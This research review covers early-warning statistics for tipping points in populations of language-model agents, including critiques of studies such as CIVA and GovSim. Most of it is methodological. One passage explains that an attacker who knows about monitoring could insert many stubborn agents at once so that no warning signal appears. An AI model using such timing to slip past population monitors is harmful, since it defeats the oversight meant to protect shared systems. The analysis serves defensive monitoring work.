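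Qian tested a mean-field theory that predicts gradual change, but the mean-field theory of De Marzo and colleagues predicts sudden jumps, so the result doesn't count against it. The result also doesn't settle what happens in a social dilemma, because the agents choosing positions could earn more by gathering together, but no agent gained by exploiting the others' cooperation.

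## Detecting drift before a population tips

An early warning signal is a statistic that changes before a population reaches a tipping point, while there may still be time to intervene. Most of these signals rely on critical slowing down, which is the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from small shocks near many kinds of tipping point. Because the effects of each shock last longer, the population's state becomes more correlated from one round to the next. The effects of successive shocks also add up, which increases the variance of the state.

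### How recovery slows in the tanh model

In the tanh model of De Marzo and colleagues, the average opinion m changes at the rate tanh(β(m + h)) − m, where one unit of time is a round in which each agent updates once on average. At a stable state this rate is zero. If a small shock moves the group a distance d away, the first term changes by β(1 − m²)d and the second by −d. The distance therefore shrinks at the rate r·d, with

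r = 1 − β(1 − m²).

After t rounds, a fraction e^(−rt) of the shock remains. The correlation between one round and the next is e^(−r), and the variance of m in a group of N agents is about (1 − m²)/(Nr).

The table applies these formulas to groups with β = 2 that have settled on an opinion their members are biased against. Fluctuations and distances are in percentage points of the group.

| Opposing bias | Agents on the other opinion | Recovery rate r | Correlation between rounds | Typical fluctuation, 1,000 agents | Distance to tipping point |
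|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.7 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 1.1 | 22 |
| 0.26 | 12% | 0.18 | 0.83 | 2.4 | 7 |

The state disappears at a bias of just under 0.27, so most of the change in the signals comes late. Near that limit, the variance roughly doubles each time the remaining distance in bias falls to a quarter of its previous value.

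Small groups may tip before they show the strongest signals. Fluctuations are about 4.5 times as large with 50 agents as with 1,000. At a bias of 0.26, they would be about 11 points in the smaller group, more than the 7 points between it and its tipping point. Such a group would probably tip by chance before the bias got that high.

Some games can reach a tipping point without slowing down first. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review, describes rising variance and correlation as signs of an approaching collapse, for example in a fishery. But in GovSim's lake, the stock doubles each month up to a hard ceiling of 100. Suppose the agents together take 49 units a month, one less than the lake can supply. If the stock loses 1 unit, it is back at 100 a month later. If it loses 3, the shortfall grows every month until the lake is empty. With steady harvests and no shocks,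 the stock would stay at exactly 100 until the harvest passed 50, so there would be no variance to measure.

### A community that can collapse

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing these signals in language models. It uses a simulated community called CIVA. In the main experiments, 25 agents running on GPT-4o share three workplaces. Each day, an agent can take a job, explore, raise a new resident or do nothing. It can also give resources away, propose merging two workplaces or attack another agent. A successful attack removes the victim. Agents remember the last three days.

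A workplace with capacity C and n workers produces

C / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6))),

which the workers share equally. The three capacities add up to 25 units. Each agent needs about 1 unit a day and starts with about eight, and an agent that runs out is removed. If 25 agents spread evenly over the workplaces, they produce about 17 units a day, too little to feed everyone. If they merged all three into one, they would produce almost 25.

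The researchers used instructions to strengthen or weaken ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power and tradition. Their "without benevolence" condition told agents that they reject benevolence and disregard other people's well-being, rather than just leaving the value out. When every agent received this instruction, the population quickly collapsed. Telling every agent to value power kept the population low, while telling every agent to reject tradition produced a brief boom before numbers levelled off.

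Zhang and colleagues then varied the chance that an agent received an instruction from 0 to 100% in 25-point steps. They measured the average population over a run relative to its starting size, and found abrupt changes at intermediate probabilities. It is unclear exactly where these changes occur because the main text and appendix differ. The main text places the change for rejecting benevolence at about 25%, while the appendix describes changes for benevolence and tradition at about 50%. For valuing power, the main text gives 75%, but the appendix reports outcomes already near zero at 50%.

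Three runs at each level are too few to settle this. Each run started with 15 agents, and each agent received the instruction at random, so at a nominal 25% the actual share would typically differ from the target by about 11 points.

The researchers estimated the distance to collapse by starting communities with between 3 and 33 agents and calculating the average daily change in population at each size. The change was zero at two sizes. The larger was a stable population, and the smaller was a threshold below which the community tended to die out. The gap between them is the number of agents a stable community can lose before it is likely to collapse. This gap corresponds to the last column of the tanh table, and doesn't show how much further the agents' values could shift before the stable population disappeared.

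They also measured how strongly the population's deviation from its average on one day correlated with its deviation on the next. In these tests, each agent had a 50% chance of receiving the instruction.

| Instruction | Gap (residents) | Correlation from day to day |
|---|---|---|
| Reject tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Reject power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |

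The correlation rises as the gap narrows, as the theory predicts. Four conditions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24.

But the signal distinguished the conditions only after the fact. It did not precede a collapse, because the researchers calculated it only from runs that did not collapse. The instructions also stayed the same throughout each run, so no outside pressure gradually pushed a community towards a tipping point. To test whether the signal can warn of a collapse, researchers would have to calculate the correlation day by day, including in runs that later collapsed, and count how often it gave a warning in each kind of run.

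The size of the correlations is also hard to trust. If shocks fade at a constant rate, a correlation of 0.993 means a shock takes about 99 days to halve, but the simulations were set to last only 50 or 100 days. A slow trend within a run, such as growth from a small starting population, would also raise the correlation.

### Twenty rounds are too few

The standard error of a correlation ρ estimated from n rounds is about √((1 − ρ²)/n). With 20 rounds and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.19, so a rise to 0.7 is only about one standard error, even if the researcher knows the earlier value exactly. If the researcher has to estimate the earlier value too, each of the two periods needs about 126 rounds for the difference to reach two standard errors. Most games researchers have run with language models last 10 to 50 rounds. In the shared lake, groups with a planted defector often collapsed within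 six months, which leaves at most six observations.

A similar shortage may explain a negative result from financial markets. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) tested whether correlation and variance rise before small investors herd. The signals performed little better than guessing. The paper attributes this to the sudden start of herding, but it calculated each signal from only 20 days of trading, so the estimates would have been very noisy anyway.

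Researchers can get around the shortage of data with language models, though not with people, by saving every agent's prompt and memory and rerunning the population many times from the same state. With 100 reruns of 20 rounds each, the standard error of the estimated correlation falls from 0.19 to about 0.02. Short series also bias the estimate downwards, and averaging reruns doesn't remove that bias. Researchers can measure the variance across reruns at a single round, without combining rounds in which conditions may have changed.

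If there is enough compute to run many copies of the population forward, counting how many tip may be more useful than any warning signal. If 10 of 100 copies tip within the next 20 rounds, the estimated risk over that period is 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. This forecast holds only if the live population faces the same conditions as the copies, with no new agents, instructions or outside events.

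### Signals from variance and from networks

Rising variance can be misleading even with plenty of data. Researchers often score a trend with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for an uninterrupted rise and around 0 when there is no trend. In Masuda (2026), *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, the average score ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across seven simulated tests with a tipping point, but was 0.87 in a control system that became noisier without one.

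Masuda's method looks for the acceleration that slowing down should produce. If u is the pressure on the system and u_c its value at the tipping point, the variance should follow

V = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b,

where a, b and γ are constants. The method raises an alarm when this curve fits clearly better than a straight line at three settings of u in a row. It detected 93% to 100% of the approaching tipping points and raised no false alarms in 200 runs of two control systems. Its estimates of where the tipping point lay were less reliable. Depending on the system, between 21% and 91% of them were off by no more than a tenth of the range between the starting pressure and the tipping point.

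Masuda's method used 100 observations at each setting and can't raise an alarm before the tenth setting, so it needs at least 1,000 observations, or 50 games of 20 rounds. Some earlier methods he cites used 250 to 2,000 observations per setting. He tested his method only on simulated systems, so it is unclear how it would perform on real data.

Observing many agents at once can replace a long series of observations. In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) measured how much the members of a network differ from one another in a single snapshot. The simple variance was an unreliable warning sign because members' connections make them permanently different from one another. In some simulations, the variance fell as the tipping point approached.

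They fixed this by subtracting each member's own earlier average before calculating the variance. In eight of ten kinds of simulation, the corrected variance accelerated before the tipping point in at least 85% of the 40 networks tested, and the lowest rate for any kind was 60%. The signal still worked well when up to 80% of the members were unobserved.

The correction would suit mixed groups of language models, in which one model may always contribute more than another. But it needs a baseline recorded when the population was far from tipping, which a new population may not have. Binary choices are also a problem, because if a share p of the agents cooperate, the variance of their choices is p(1 − p), which gives no information beyond the average. Amounts contributed would be more informative, as would the probabilities that Tewolde and colleagues had their agents state. Bandara and colleagues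 measured warning time as a share of the range of pressure still remaining, which does not translate directly into rounds.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index, a score designed specifically for language models that combines twelve measures. These cover the consistency of answers, tool use, agreement between agents, and errors and human corrections. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline, and a score that stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions triggers an alarm.

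Rath's figures for how quickly agents drift, and how much this harms their work, are projections from simulated workflows, so they aren't evidence that the index detects drift in real agents. The paper also describes a component that declined 46% as the fastest to decline and one that declined 45% as the most resilient. The index has a further weakness for games because it treats agreement as a sign of stability, and a population that has tipped to a bad convention can be just as unanimous as before.

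### Warnings in a game played by millions of people

The largest test of warning signals in a human game comes from r/place, a Reddit event in which users drew pictures on a shared canvas. In 2022, 10.4 million people took part. Each user could change the colour of at most one pixel every five minutes. Groups defended their pictures while others tried to replace them. r/place isn't an economic game, because it had no money at stake and no official goal, but the players competed for limited space.

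In *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025) trained a program to predict the time until a picture's next transition. They counted a transition when more than 35% of the picture's pixels differed from its recent appearance and this share was more than six times its average over the previous three hours. The program used 175 measurements, including how many users were active, how quickly defenders repaired pixels and how coordinated the changes were.

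The program detected half of the transitions due within 20 minutes, with a false-positive rate of 3.6%. It did almost as well on the 2023 event when trained only on data from 2022. Variance was the best of the standard signals but did much worse than the program.

Even with a false-positive rate of 3.6%, most alarms can be wrong. Suppose a transition is imminent in 1% of 10,000 checks. The program would catch 50 of the 100 real cases and raise about 356 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

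For 27% of transitions, the program did no better than chance at identifying the last 20 minutes beforehand, and for 41% it did no better at identifying the last hour. Pictures close to a transition often showed recovery slowing strongly, but there was also a milder speedup beforehand, when defenders repaired damage unusually quickly. An alarm that reacted only to slower recovery would miss that speedup.

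The study also shows how easily a warning system can appear to work. An early version of the program learned to recognise calm periods, because only changes that followed a calm period counted as transitions. Falmagne and colleagues had to remove the unstable periods from the data so that calm alone no longer predicted a transition.

### False alarms and sudden shocks

Researchers who examine only populations that collapsed can't tell how often the same signal appears in populations that survive. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compares five honey bee colonies that collapsed after a mite infestation with five treated colonies that survived. Variance and correlation often rose in the collapsing colonies, as the theory predicts, but they frequently rose in the healthy ones too.

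The researchers scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random collapsing colony as more endangered than a random surviving one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With daily temperatures, variance scored 0.32 and correlation 0.48. With readings every 20 minutes, they scored 0.53 and 0.38. A fall in the average temperature did best, scoring 0.57 with daily temperatures and 0.66 with the 20-minute readings. With only ten colonies, guessing could easily produce even a score of 0.66.

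Proverbio and colleagues distinguish between a signal that exists in theory, one that can be measured and one that is useful for prediction. In their simulations, a colony slowed down as it approached collapse, but a year of data gave no lasting, statistically significant signal. Even under ideal conditions, the signal took about 1,600 days to appear. Signals in language-model populations could also exist in theory without being measurable or predictive, so any new signal should at least do better than watching average cooperation.

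A signal may also come too late. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) looked for warnings in discussions between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack. Its main signal was the variance of a measure of how far the speakers diverged in emotional meaning. This signal was clear when the analysis included the last turn before the attack, but without that turn the result no longer held after correction for multiple tests.

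A sudden shock can tip a population that shows no sign of weakness. In the earlier example of 50 agents with β = 2 and a bias of 0.1 towards the opinion they hold, the recovery rate is about 0.89, better than any in the table, yet 15 stubborn agents arriving together can tip the group. No statistic computed from the group's earlier play could reveal the attack, because nothing about the group changes until the newcomers arrive. If the stubborn agents joined one at a time, recovery would slow, which could give a warning. An attacker who knew about the monitoring would have good reason to send them all at once.

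### Watching, measuring beforehand and testing recovery

Watching a population's play is the least intrusive approach, but it needs long records and can't anticipate a sudden attack. Measuring agents' response curves before deployment requires no record of group play. Showing an agent 11 group compositions, 100 times each, takes 1,100 calls to the model and gives each response probability with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The fitted curve gives the distance to the tipping point and the number of stubborn agents needed to reach it, so this is the only one of these approaches that can assess an attack before it begins.

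The curve may not describe the agents once they are playing, because it depends on the wording of the prompt, and agents with memories may respond differently after a few rounds. Mixed groups need a separate curve for each model. Researchers could repeat the measurement during the game, using copies of the agents with their current memories. When agents follow strategies written as code, as in the study by Willis and colleagues, researchers can also run the code against possible histories of play in advance.

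A third approach is to disturb the population slightly and measure how quickly it recovers. Suppose a researcher changes the opinions of 5 agents in a group of 50 with β = 2. In the tanh model, about 2.3 of the 5 changes remain on average after one round with no opposing bias, and about 3.5 remain with an opposing bias of 0.2. The difference of about one agent is smaller than the random variation in a single run, so detecting it would take a few dozen runs of each group. The disturbance can also cause the collapse it is meant to predict. At a bias of 0.26, changing 4 agents would push the group past its tipping point, so it is safer to run the test on copies of the population.

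De Marzo and colleagues ran the closest experiment with language models, a test with temporary stubborn agents, but it showed only whether a group returned to its old opinion. A recovery test would also have to measure how quickly the group returned, and use shocks small enough not to tip it.

No published study appears to have measured warning time in an economic game played by language models. Studies of shared resources usually report how long a group survived. Gupta and colleagues, for example, reported survival time and the harvest as a share of the largest sustainable harvest.

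The harvest ratio could serve as a warning when the experimenter knows how the resource regrows and the danger comes from the total harvest. In the earlier GovSim example, where five agents each take 11 units instead of 10, the ratio is 1.1 in the first month. That single observation gives three months' warning, while the variance of a steady harvest gives none. In a naming game or an opinion group, the rules don't determine a safe limit, so researchers would first have to measure how the agents respond to one another.
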